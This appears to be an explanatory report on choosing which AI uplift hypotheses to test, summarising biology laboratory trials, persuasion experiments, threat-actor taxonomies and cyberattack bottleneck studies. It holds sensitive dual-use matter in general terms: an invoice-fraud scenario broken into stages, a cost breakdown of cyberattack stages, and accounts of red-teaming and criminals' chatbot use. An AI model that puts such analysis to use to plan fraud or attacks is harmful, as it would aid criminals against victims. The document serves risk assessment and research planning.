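# How to prioritise which AI uplift hypotheses to test when empirical research is expensive

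## What an uplift hypothesis is and why testing one is expensive

An uplift hypothesis is a claim that access to an AI system makes a group of people better able to cause a particular harm than they would be without it. A common example is the claim that chatbots enable people with no training in biology to do the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. Others concern hacking, fraud or political manipulation. AI developers have publicly promised to check for some of these effects. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to track whether its models give novices meaningful extra help towards biological threats, Anthropic to identify models that significantly help people deploy weapons of mass destruction, and Google to track help with major cyberattacks.

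The direct way to test such a claim is to give the AI system to some people, withhold it from others, and compare how far each group gets. This takes months and a lot of money, and suitable participants are often hard to find. There are far more claims than anyone can test this way.

### The terms

Uplift is the increase in a person's or group's ability to do something when they have access to an AI system, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Researchers express it as a difference (the success rate rises by ten percentage points) or as a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, so 1.0 means no uplift and 2.0 means a doubling. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the system has given people a new ability. However, the same ratio can imply very different amounts of harm. A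 rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts as 2.0, and so does a rise from 30% to 60%.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for this kind of research, collects conflicting definitions of "uplift" from different organisations. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance from AI access as uplift. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems, applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human user involved, so "uplift" in a developer's document is not always evidence about people.

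The baseline is what the actor could achieve without the AI system, for example with a web search. It affects measured uplift as much as the AI system does, because a weak baseline makes any tool look powerful. The baseline also changes over time. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so researchers who want to compare against "the internet without AI" have to create that condition deliberately.

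Strictly, an uplift hypothesis is a testable claim that a specific kind of AI system gives a specific kind of actor uplift on a specific harmful task. For example, researchers have tested almost exactly the hypothesis that people with almost no laboratory experience are more likely to complete a set of basic virology tasks in eight weeks if they have mid-2025 chatbots as well as the internet. "AI helps terrorists" does not qualify because it specifies neither the AI system nor the task.

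An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have an AI system with people who do not. Most assign people to the groups at random, so that only chance and the AI system can explain a difference between them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies, and 15 of the 16 studies they discussed were randomised controlled trials (RCTs).

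Benchmarks and red-teaming are cheaper tests that work well as screens before a more expensive study, but they leave out the user and don't measure uplift. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for the model alone. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This shows what the model could tell someone who asked well, but not whether a novice would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer, or have the manual skill to act on a correct one. In red-teaming, experts probe the model for harmful output. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises usually stop once the model produces harmful text, and rarely check how far the same person would have got with a search engine.

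### The laboratory trial of 2025

The largest public uplift study in a physical biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, run by the research organisation Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.) The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to work with the internet alone. The other 77 also had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

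Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August. They worked alone on five tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and a stocked laboratory, but no protocols. The only training they received was safety training and a general four-hour introduction to chatbots.

The comparison required many precautions, few of which a benchmark of multiple-choice questions would need. The team issued its own laptops and phones, blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network, cut off email and messaging, and kept the two groups in separate spaces. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed them across groups so that the people scoring them could not tell who had used AI. An ethics board approved the protocol, and an advisory board of biosecurity and national security experts considered whether publication was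 safe.

The team chose completion of the three core tasks as its main outcome in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

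Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned beforehand. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a loss of about a quarter) to 2.62, and puts the probability of some gain at 85.5%. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful number in the paper. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that should worry safety researchers, and the trial makes an effect that large very unlikely for these novices, models and tasks, although it does not rule out a twofold effect.

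That gap is due to sample size. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate panel of specialists and practised forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were near 6%. At that level, the team calculated, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial needs roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. This trial had less than a quarter of that number. Nobody could have known this before running it, because the novices' baseline was one of the things in dispute.

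The reasons for the weak result are also unsettled. Hong and colleagues suggest that laboratory work depends on know-how that is hard to convey in text (both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot), and that novices may not know how to get good answers from the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, which fits the second explanation, but people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which counts slightly against it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. They also found that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the result is weaker evidence about current models than it would be if the main obstacle was participants' lack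 of manual skill.

Testing also takes time. The fieldwork ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months later. Even during the trial, the AI group gained access to new models: OpenAI's GPT-5 with two weeks left, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The paper's title usefully includes "Mid-2025", because such results go out of date fast.

### Money, staff and time

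The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took the dedicated work of four people for more than a year. Hong and colleagues give no budget, so these figures come from a post on the trial's lessons by someone who helped to run it, published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems.

METR's post argues that money is less of an obstacle than people assume. Two leading biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build, which puts a trial in the same range, and skilled staff are scarcer than money, especially people who can run operations. But once a benchmark exists, anyone can run it on the next model for a small fraction of the original price, whereas a trial of the next model needs new participants. The post concedes that benchmarks are cheap to reuse, but replies that models now outgrow them within months, which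 spreads the building cost over a short life. It adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so a second AI system is easy to include once the participants are in place. That applies to systems that exist at the time of the trial, but for a later one, as an interviewee of Paskov and colleagues said, "You'd have to recruit a new group of participants." The post also advertises jobs at Active Site, which is a reason to discount its optimism about further trials slightly.

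Despite its cost, the trial directly tested only one route to harm, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The post's author thinks the result also gives some information about other routes, because benchmark scores tend to rise together across fields. But studying whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder, because expert teams are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define without an established protocol, and the work needs closer oversight.

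The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 describe similar trouble across many fields. Their 16 studies had a median of 110 participants and ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000. Rigorous studies of long tasks may take months or years from design to completion. The interview study gives no cost figures, but one interviewee who wanted practising lawyers had to use law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. The problem is worse for research on misuse, because researchers can't recruit actual terrorists or criminals and have to use students or professionals instead.

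Several of their complaints are about interpretation more than speed:

- The AI system can change during the study. One interviewee, planning a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that the same model had begun to refuse far more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available.
- Members of the control group can cheat. A patient in a drug trial cannot easily get hold of the drug, but almost anyone can open a chatbot.
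- People get better at using AI, so the same study six months later would measure a different population.
- To make a study feasible at all, researchers have to pick one pathway to the harm. Finding no uplift there does not rule out the pathways they left alone.

The last of these seems the most important for anyone choosing what to test, because it limits how reassuring a null result can be. These findings come from a small sample (53 people approached, 16 willing, one of them from an AI company), but little in them conflicts with the laboratory trial.

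Even a very small study is slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees and a task of about three days. Four of the five people with AI finished within two attempts, compared with three of the five without it, a difference too small to show whether AI helped. The researchers warn that such studies can take months to plan and run. They don't publish a budget.

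The cost of a test also depends on its statistical standards, which the field has not agreed on. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and would keep the conventional 5% significance threshold but require a 95% chance of detecting the effect that matters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the threshold for new causal claims at 0.5%. With an 80% chance of detection, moving from 5% to 0.5% requires about 70% more participants. That increase is inconvenient for a software experiment, but it could prevent a study in a laboratory with a fixed number of benches.

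### Persuasion, a cheaper case

Testing costs much less when researchers can observe the outcome in a web browser within 15 minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

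The toughest human opponents in the first experiment were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who researched the issues for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI shifted it 4.6 points more than they did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising small donations for Save the Children.

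Among people whom the researchers reached again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Some of the debaters practised with an AI coaching tool before the second experiment, but none of the experiments tested a person who had AI help during the conversation. Instead, they compared AI with human persuaders whom a campaign could hire. That comparison seems right for an organisation that can deploy chatbots to thousands of voters, but wrong for a lone fraudster who uses a chatbot to polish his own messages.

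Hackenburg and colleagues give no overall budget, but they report paying about £12 an hour to the people being persuaded, £30 to debaters and £140 to canvassers. At a typical 14 minutes each, the conversations come to roughly £50,000 in participants' pay. That excludes waiting time and questionnaires, the persuaders' fees, the software and the researchers' salaries, so the total must be much higher. The study still answered its main question precisely, whereas $1.9 million of laboratory research did not. Persuasion is easier to test because researchers can safely measure a version of the real outcome on ordinary people recruited online. A biology trial needs weeks of skilled work in a secure room and must use a stand-in for the harmful task.

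Most of the hypotheses that worry governments look more like the biology case, and there is little public evidence on them. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulated nine published tests, as of January 2026, of people using language models on harmful tasks. Eight concern biological, chemical or related weapons and one concerns hacking, and four of the nine were published without a sample size. METR's post proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year. Three kinds of actor, ten harmful tasks and two kinds of AI system already make sixty separate hypotheses. Testing them all at two trials a year would take thirty years, and the systems tested will be obsolete within one or two. Funders therefore have to choose a few hypotheses for trials and rely on weaker evidence for the rest.

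## Turning broad worries into a list of testable hypotheses

"AI helps fraudsters" is too broad a claim for a funder to rank. Ranking a claim means estimating how likely it is, how much harm would follow if it were true, and what a test would cost. This claim is almost certainly true, because some fraudster has surely saved time with a chatbot. But the harm could be anything from a few stolen dollars to billions, and a funder can't estimate the cost of an experiment without knowing who would take part or what they would do.

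A funder can rank a claim once the claim specifies the actor, the task, the AI system and the actor's access to it, the baseline, the outcome measure, the size of effect that would matter, and the time horizon.

### From a worry to a hypothesis

AI developers are often vague about the people they worry about, much as "fraudsters" could mean a teenager with a phone or a criminal business with a hundred staff. For a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. On weapons, Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert" and Google DeepMind's to "low to medium resourced actors". The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. Zhang objects that two companies can appear to measure the same risk while assuming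 different attackers, so nobody can compare their results.

Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels, with money, for instance, running from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Zhang designed the scheme for weapons and hacking, but it works as a checklist for fraud too. For example, the attacker might be one person with no experience of fraud, who can use a chatbot but not modify one, and has an ordinary laptop, less than $1,000 and a week to spare.

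The task also needs narrowing, say to invoice fraud, where a fraudster poses as a supplier and persuades an accounts clerk to send a payment to a new bank account. This has several stages: choosing a firm, finding out who supplies it, writing the emails, answering the clerk's questions and moving the money. A chatbot might help a lot with the emails but hardly at all with moving the money. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring the stages of biological work separately, from finding information to recovering from failure, because existing studies cover different stages and their estimates aren't directly comparable. The example here starts with choosing a firm and ends when the clerk approves the payment, so it excludes moving the money.

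The AI system could be a commercial chatbot with its safeguards on, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. The choice changes the hypothesis, because a test of the commercial chatbot is partly a test of its refusals. The system also has to fit the actor, and the actor in the example can't modify a model to remove its safeguards, so the example uses an ordinary subscription to a leading chatbot.

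*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that researchers can design a control group in many ways and may struggle to simulate a realistic baseline. For invoice fraud, a fair baseline is web search without AI summaries, plus the scam templates that a beginner can already find online. If the baseline left out the templates, the study would credit the chatbot for text that is available free.

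The outcome should be something researchers can count. Instead of defrauding real companies, they could recruit people who do accounts work, give them a simulated inbox that mixes honest and fraudulent requests, and count how many approve the fraudulent payment. The measure should be able to show a loss as well as a gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word presumes an improvement. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue against treating uplift as a yes-or-no question. They learned more than they had expected from watching how their volunteers used the AI system, and want outcome measures that describe changes in behaviour. Such measures are useful when designing a study, but a funder comparing dozens of hypotheses still needs one main number for each.

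*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to state explicitly how large an effect would matter. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write attack plans, some with a pre-release AI model and some without, and had specialists grade the plans. The researchers count a difference as material only if it is statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons and equals at least a tenth of the scale, or ten percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%.

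This rule is demanding for rare outcomes. The technical specialists put the average chance that an AI-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6%. A rise from 1% to 3% would triple the risk but would not count as material on that measure. It seems better to set the threshold by working backwards from the harm that would justify action. For invoice fraud, where each success costs a similar amount, a doubling of the approval rate is a reasonable threshold.

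The time horizon has two parts that people easily confuse. The first is how long the actor has. Gupta and colleagues gave participants six hours for a first plan, and told graders to make allowances because a real attacker might have weeks or months. The second is how long the claim is supposed to hold, which matters because models keep changing.

The finished hypothesis is that a person with no experience of fraud will get at least twice as many accounts clerks to redirect a payment using the chatbots available over the next twelve months as they would using web search and scam templates. In both cases, the person works alone for a week with less than $1,000. People who disagree about this claim can each say how likely they think it is to be true, and they can estimate what a test would cost. But the claim covers only a small part of the original worry, so a funder needs a list of such claims.

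### Generating a list and cutting it down

The usual way to generate a list of hypotheses is to combine types of actor, target and method. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, did this for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it.

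They took their categories from existing lists where they could, so that others could repeat the exercise. For actors, they used RAND's five levels, from OC1 (amateur attempts by hobbyist hackers) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). For targets, they suggested official lists of critical infrastructure, such as the American list of sixteen sectors. For methods, they started with seven types of attack, including phishing and malware, from an earlier analysis of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Combining the three lists gives 560 combinations (5 × 16 × 7). They considered adding the attacker's intent and the target's defences as dimensions, but decided that actor, target and method largely determine both.

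Two principles removed most of the combinations. The team favoured scenarios that historical data show to be common, and dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets. They then selected for the different ways in which AI could help:

- *Capability*: the attacker does something better, or does something that was previously too hard.
- *Throughput*: the attacker does the same thing much more often.
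- *Novelty*: the attacker does something that was previously impossible, such as overcoming a defence through the sheer number and variety of attacks.

When they applied the method, the researchers also merged the infrastructure sectors into four broad types of target and replaced the seven attack types with fuller sequences, because a type such as phishing is only one step in an attack. They removed near-duplicates and scenarios where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. After several rounds with four cybersecurity experts, they had nine scenarios.

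| Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Financially attractive or data-rich organisations | Phishing and impersonation by email |
| OC2 | Same | Buying passwords, then stealing data for extortion |
| OC2 | Same | Phishing and password-stealing malware, to sell access to other criminals |
| OC3 | Same | Flooding a service with traffic |
| OC3 | Same, small companies | Ransomware with data theft |
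| OC3 | Same, large companies | Ransomware with data theft |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage of industrial controls through office networks |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage of industrial controls through office networks |
| OC5 | Government, defence and communications | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form |

The invoice fraud example would fit in the first row. No row is a complete uplift hypothesis yet, because each still lacks an AI system, a baseline, an outcome and an effect size. But a list of nine is short enough for someone to fill in these details properly.

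The rule about expected uplift is somewhat suspect because it uses current opinion about whether AI helps to decide which hypotheses get tested. It is safe for removing absurd cases, but a funder who applies it strictly will never discover that experts were wrong about a hypothesis they dismissed. Dropping hypotheses because they are inconvenient to test is worse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) builds its biological scenarios from environments, threat sources and capabilities, but leaves out autonomous biological research and the combination of language models with specialised biological tools because no standard benchmarks existed for them. It does so while acknowledging that these could provide "qualitatively different levels of uplift". A missing benchmark should raise the estimated cost of a test, but it is not evidence about whether the hypothesis is true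 or important.

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI acknowledge that their procedure favours historically common scenarios. Experts suggested that AI might produce entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with AI-driven worms, and a search through past incidents will not find these. The researchers respond that the bias may be justified over the twelve months they considered, because new scenarios probably make up a small part of the total risk in that time.

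This is a fair defence of a risk estimate for the coming year, but it is much weaker as a guide to what to study. A large trial can take more than a year from planning to publication, so its results will inform decisions about a later period. Estimating risk as a multiple of a baseline also fails when the baseline is zero. The cyber report gives the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium processing plant, which the researchers assume does not happen now, so someone has to estimate the absolute number of attacks from scratch. A funder can partly offset the bias against unprecedented harms by reserving some money for them.

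### Novices or experts

People disagree more about which actor to test than about any other part of the hypothesis, especially in biology. The main argument for testing novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if they had the means. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, but its 200,000 holders of biology doctorates would include only 0.2 on average. On these invented figures, AI that raised each malicious novice's chance of success by 1 in 15,000 would do as much damage as AI that raised each malicious expert's chance by ten percentage points.

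Gupta and colleagues also recruited people with little training, for different reasons. They argue that people with no relevant education could not act on a model's advice, and that including skilled people, who can already plan an attack, would mix existing ability with the effect of AI and inflate the result. The argument about skilled people is wrong if researchers randomise experts separately, because the experts without AI would have the same existing ability. Their better argument is that most developers' policies are about whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, and a study of experts doesn't test that.

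The main reason to test experts is that they should benefit from a new model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. By the time novices can complete a whole laboratory procedure with AI, experts may have been using similar help for years, and policymakers who wait for evidence of novice uplift will react late. Experts may also do more damage per attempt. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest improvement in their abilities could matter more.

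Past attackers are also evidence for this view, though weaker evidence than they seem. People with graduate training led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and the FBI concluded that a senior American biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But before AI, mostly trained people could get that far, so we can't tell from these cases how many untrained people would try if it became easier.

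The most useful evidence on timing would come from giving experts and novices the same tasks with each new generation of models. If experts' gains appeared a generation earlier, that would support testing experts for early warning. If both groups improved together, testing novices would be enough, and they are easier to recruit. The existing evidence is mixed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with language models beat expert baselines on several computer-based biology tests, which suggests that novices are not far behind on questions of knowledge. In a laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear gain for novices in physical work. In cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help low-level or high-level attackers more, but this is weak evidence because the uplift estimates for eight of the nine scenarios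 came from language models playing the part of experts.

The argument from numbers needs different evidence. It depends on whether novices' chance of completing an entire attack rises measurably above zero, which a study can help establish, and on how common malicious intent is in each group, which only intelligence gathering can help establish.

Expert studies are also harder to run because experts differ so much that two small groups may be unequal by chance. One solution is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a matched task without it, in random order, and so serves as their own comparison.

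The two sides are partly answering different questions, since novices may account for more of the eventual harm while experts give earlier warning of it. Both belong on the list as separate hypotheses. For early warning, the best people to test may be those in between, who have some training but lack a particular skill. Current definitions treat this group inconsistently. Anthropic's policy, as Zhang quotes it, covers people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)", whereas Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a completed chemistry degree from their chemical study. A reassuring result from that study would not show whether AI helps people with undergraduate chemistry degrees, whom Anthropic's policy covers.

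### When to merge two hypotheses

Two hypotheses should become one entry on the list when a single study would test both. This usually requires the same kind of participants, the same baseline and the same scoring. For example, an invoice fraud study would probably be the same whether the target is a plumbing supplier or a furniture shop, so listing them separately would count one study twice.

Gupta and colleagues used one study to test whether the model helps people write an attack plan from scratch and whether it helps them improve an existing one. One group planned without the model, then revised with it on a second day. Another planned only without it, and a third had it from the start. The first day's plans without the model could serve as the comparison for both questions. The answer about revision is less reliable, because nobody spent a second day revising without the model, so some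 of the improvement could come from four more hours of work. A merged study needs an adequate comparison for each question, and each extra question makes statistical significance harder to reach or requires more participants.

The same researchers could not merge the four types of weapon. Each had its own limits on participants' previous training and its own attack scenario, and only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Averaging the results across the four could have hidden that uplift.

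Similar hypotheses should also stay separate when researchers want to learn about the difference between them. SaferAI removed near-duplicates but kept separate hypotheses for small and large targets in both ransomware and sabotage, because it wanted to know whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger, better-defended victims. Likewise, invoice fraud by beginners and by experienced fraudsters should remain two hypotheses, even if one study recruits both groups and reports their results separately.

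## Using intelligence and incident reports to judge plausibility

Once a funder has a list of well-defined hypotheses, they need to estimate each one's plausibility, meaning the probability that it is true given present evidence. Some of that evidence comes from benchmarks and experiments, and the rest comes from intelligence signals. These are information from agencies, police, companies or incident records about what malicious actors want, try or achieve. Signals cost far less than a trial and concern real criminals instead of student volunteers, but few directly address uplift.

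### What each kind of signal can show

A signal can be evidence of intent, attempted use, successful use or uplift. In the invoice fraud example, a forum post asking which chatbot writes the best supplier emails shows intent. A chat log in which someone has a chatbot write such emails shows attempted use. The use is successful if one of those emails leads an accounts clerk to redirect a payment. There is uplift only if the fraudster also did better than they would have with web search and scam templates. Most signals show only intent or attempted use.

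| Signal | What it mostly shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies' assessments | Intent, sometimes successful use | The evidence behind the judgement is often secret |
| Police and fraud data | Successful crimes and losses | Victims rarely know whether the criminal used AI |
| AI companies' threat reports | Attempted use, sometimes successful use | Companies choose the cases and see mainly their own models |
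| Usage data, such as chat logs | Attempted use | The log usually ends before the crime |
| Incident databases | Successful attacks | Undetected and unreported cases are missing |
| Criminal forums | Intent | Sellers exaggerate and users boast |

Police data would be the most useful source for fraud if police routinely recorded the use of AI. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* summarises a four-month study with the Alan Turing Institute, in which researchers interviewed people from government, industry and law enforcement. They found widespread evidence that AI-enabled crime was accelerating, particularly financial crime, phishing and romance scams. They recommend that a new British taskforce collate police data on criminals' use of AI, and that police intelligence systematically inform AI testing. The collated data would help testers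 a lot, because a fraud statistic that records only the loss doesn't help them choose between a hypothesis about chatbots and one about stolen passwords.

Chat logs can show unusually clearly what users intend. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports. But each company normally has only its own logs, and attackers use models from several companies. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that a single operator connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools, so any one developer would have seen only part of the operation. Biasini's *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026) partly avoids this problem by using prompt logs that his team at Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected from attackers' own machines,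 which were running tools from several AI companies. Those logs probably over-represent attackers who are careless with their machines.

Even a complete log would leave AI's contribution uncertain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious actors typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, so when a scam succeeds, the chatbot may have been decisive or may only have corrected the spelling.

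Intent is also weak evidence for an uplift hypothesis because people often want to use tools before they know whether they work. A surge of interest among fraudsters should raise a funder's estimate of impact, because more people would exploit any uplift, but it should barely change the estimate of plausibility. Continued use is slightly better evidence, since fraudsters who pay for the same tool month after month probably find that it helps.

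### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, helps to separate these kinds of evidence. It divides the assessment of a malicious use into three stages: plausibility (can the AI system do it at all?), performance (how well does it do it?) and observed use (do people use it for this in practice?). The framework covers the likelihood of misuse but not its severity, which CSET leaves to other research.

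Their definition of "plausibility" is narrower than this report's. A chatbot that can write one convincing supplier email passes their plausibility stage, even if the hypothesis that it doubles a beginner's success has a probability of only 0.05.

Researchers usually assess plausibility in this narrow sense by red-teaming, which is fast and can be done before a model's release. A single success shows that a use is plausible, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because a better prompt, an extra tool or further training might have brought out the ability. Goldstein and Sastry mention research in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a prompt improved a model's performance. They suggest leaving a safety margin by treating a use as plausible if the system comes close enough that such improvements could make it succeed.

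Performance covers benchmarks, experiments and comparisons with other tools, including uplift studies. Goldstein and Sastry use a 2023 exercise to show why comparing with other tools matters. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the media, but it didn't test whether the students could have done as well with Google.

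Some performance tests come close to real conditions. In one, researchers sent letters written by humans and by a language model to 7,132 American state legislators, whose offices replied to the AI-written letters only a few per cent less often. However, the senders were standing in for real propagandists, because it would be unethical to give propagandists a new model to see what they do with it.

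Researchers who have data on how people actually use a system don't need substitutes for it. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording who uses the system, what for and how often, because expectations about all three are often wrong. In the 1980s, American government analysts worried that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. Data on observed use exclude everyone who avoided detection, however, and collecting more public cases doesn't correct for this if the secret cases are systematically different. Misuse of today's model also may not predict misuse of the next one.

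Of these stages, evidence about performance usually bears most directly on an uplift hypothesis. Observed use is not the highest form of proof, because criminals may use a chatbot that gives them no advantage over a search engine, or may not yet have discovered a large advantage that a chatbot offers.

### Google DeepMind's framework

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the fullest published example of using intelligence to choose what to test. It starts with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, by actors from over 20 countries. It combines these with a public database of significant cyber incidents and detailed records from Mandiant, Google's incident response business.

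The attempts included requests for more persuasive "business email compromise" messages, the type of fraud in the invoice example. Google therefore had direct evidence that people had tried to use AI in a way very close to that hypothesis, though the requests don't show whether any clerk paid.

The team selected types of attack by three criteria: how prevalent they are in real incidents, how severe the consequences can be, and how likely they are to benefit from AI. This produced seven types:

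- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a target with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw unknown to the software's developer
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page.

The team relied partly on existing misuse to judge whether an attack would benefit from AI, so an attack for which nobody had yet tried AI was less likely to make the list.

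The team then looked for the bottlenecks in each type of attack, meaning the steps that take a large share of the attacker's total effort or skill. It set the threshold at 10% of total resources, because AI help with a small step saves the attacker little. If building the malware takes 40% of the effort, AI that halves this work saves 20% of the total, whereas halving a step that takes 3% saves only 1.5%.

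Rodriguez and colleagues drew up a list of candidate bottlenecks from Mandiant's records and then checked it with ten of Google's offensive security experts. They chose thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the working days and direct expenses that a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. A second expert commented on any attack that only one had assessed. The team converted the days into money at $500,000 a year.

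| Stage of attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (building the malicious tools) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (stealing, spying or destroying) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation (breaking in through a flaw) | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | 4 | 8% |
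| Command and control (directing the tools remotely) | 3 | 6% |
| Installation (keeping a foothold) | 2 | 3% |

These figures are rough, because SolarWinds alone raised the average cost of "actions on objectives" from $16,500 to $525,000. A bigger limitation for choosing uplift studies is that the experts estimated what each stage would cost a professional. A beginner may get stuck at a stage that takes a professional an afternoon, so the results are a better guide to hypotheses about professionals than about beginners. For invoice fraud by beginners, it would be better to ask fraud investigators where beginners usually fail.

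Finally, the team ran an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges from the company Pattern Labs, each testing at least one bottleneck skill. The model solved 11 of them: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection (40%) and lowest for exploiting vulnerabilities (6.25%). Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. The framework's stated aim is to measure how far AI cuts an attacker's costs, but the model worked alone, so the exercise was a screening test rather than an uplift study.

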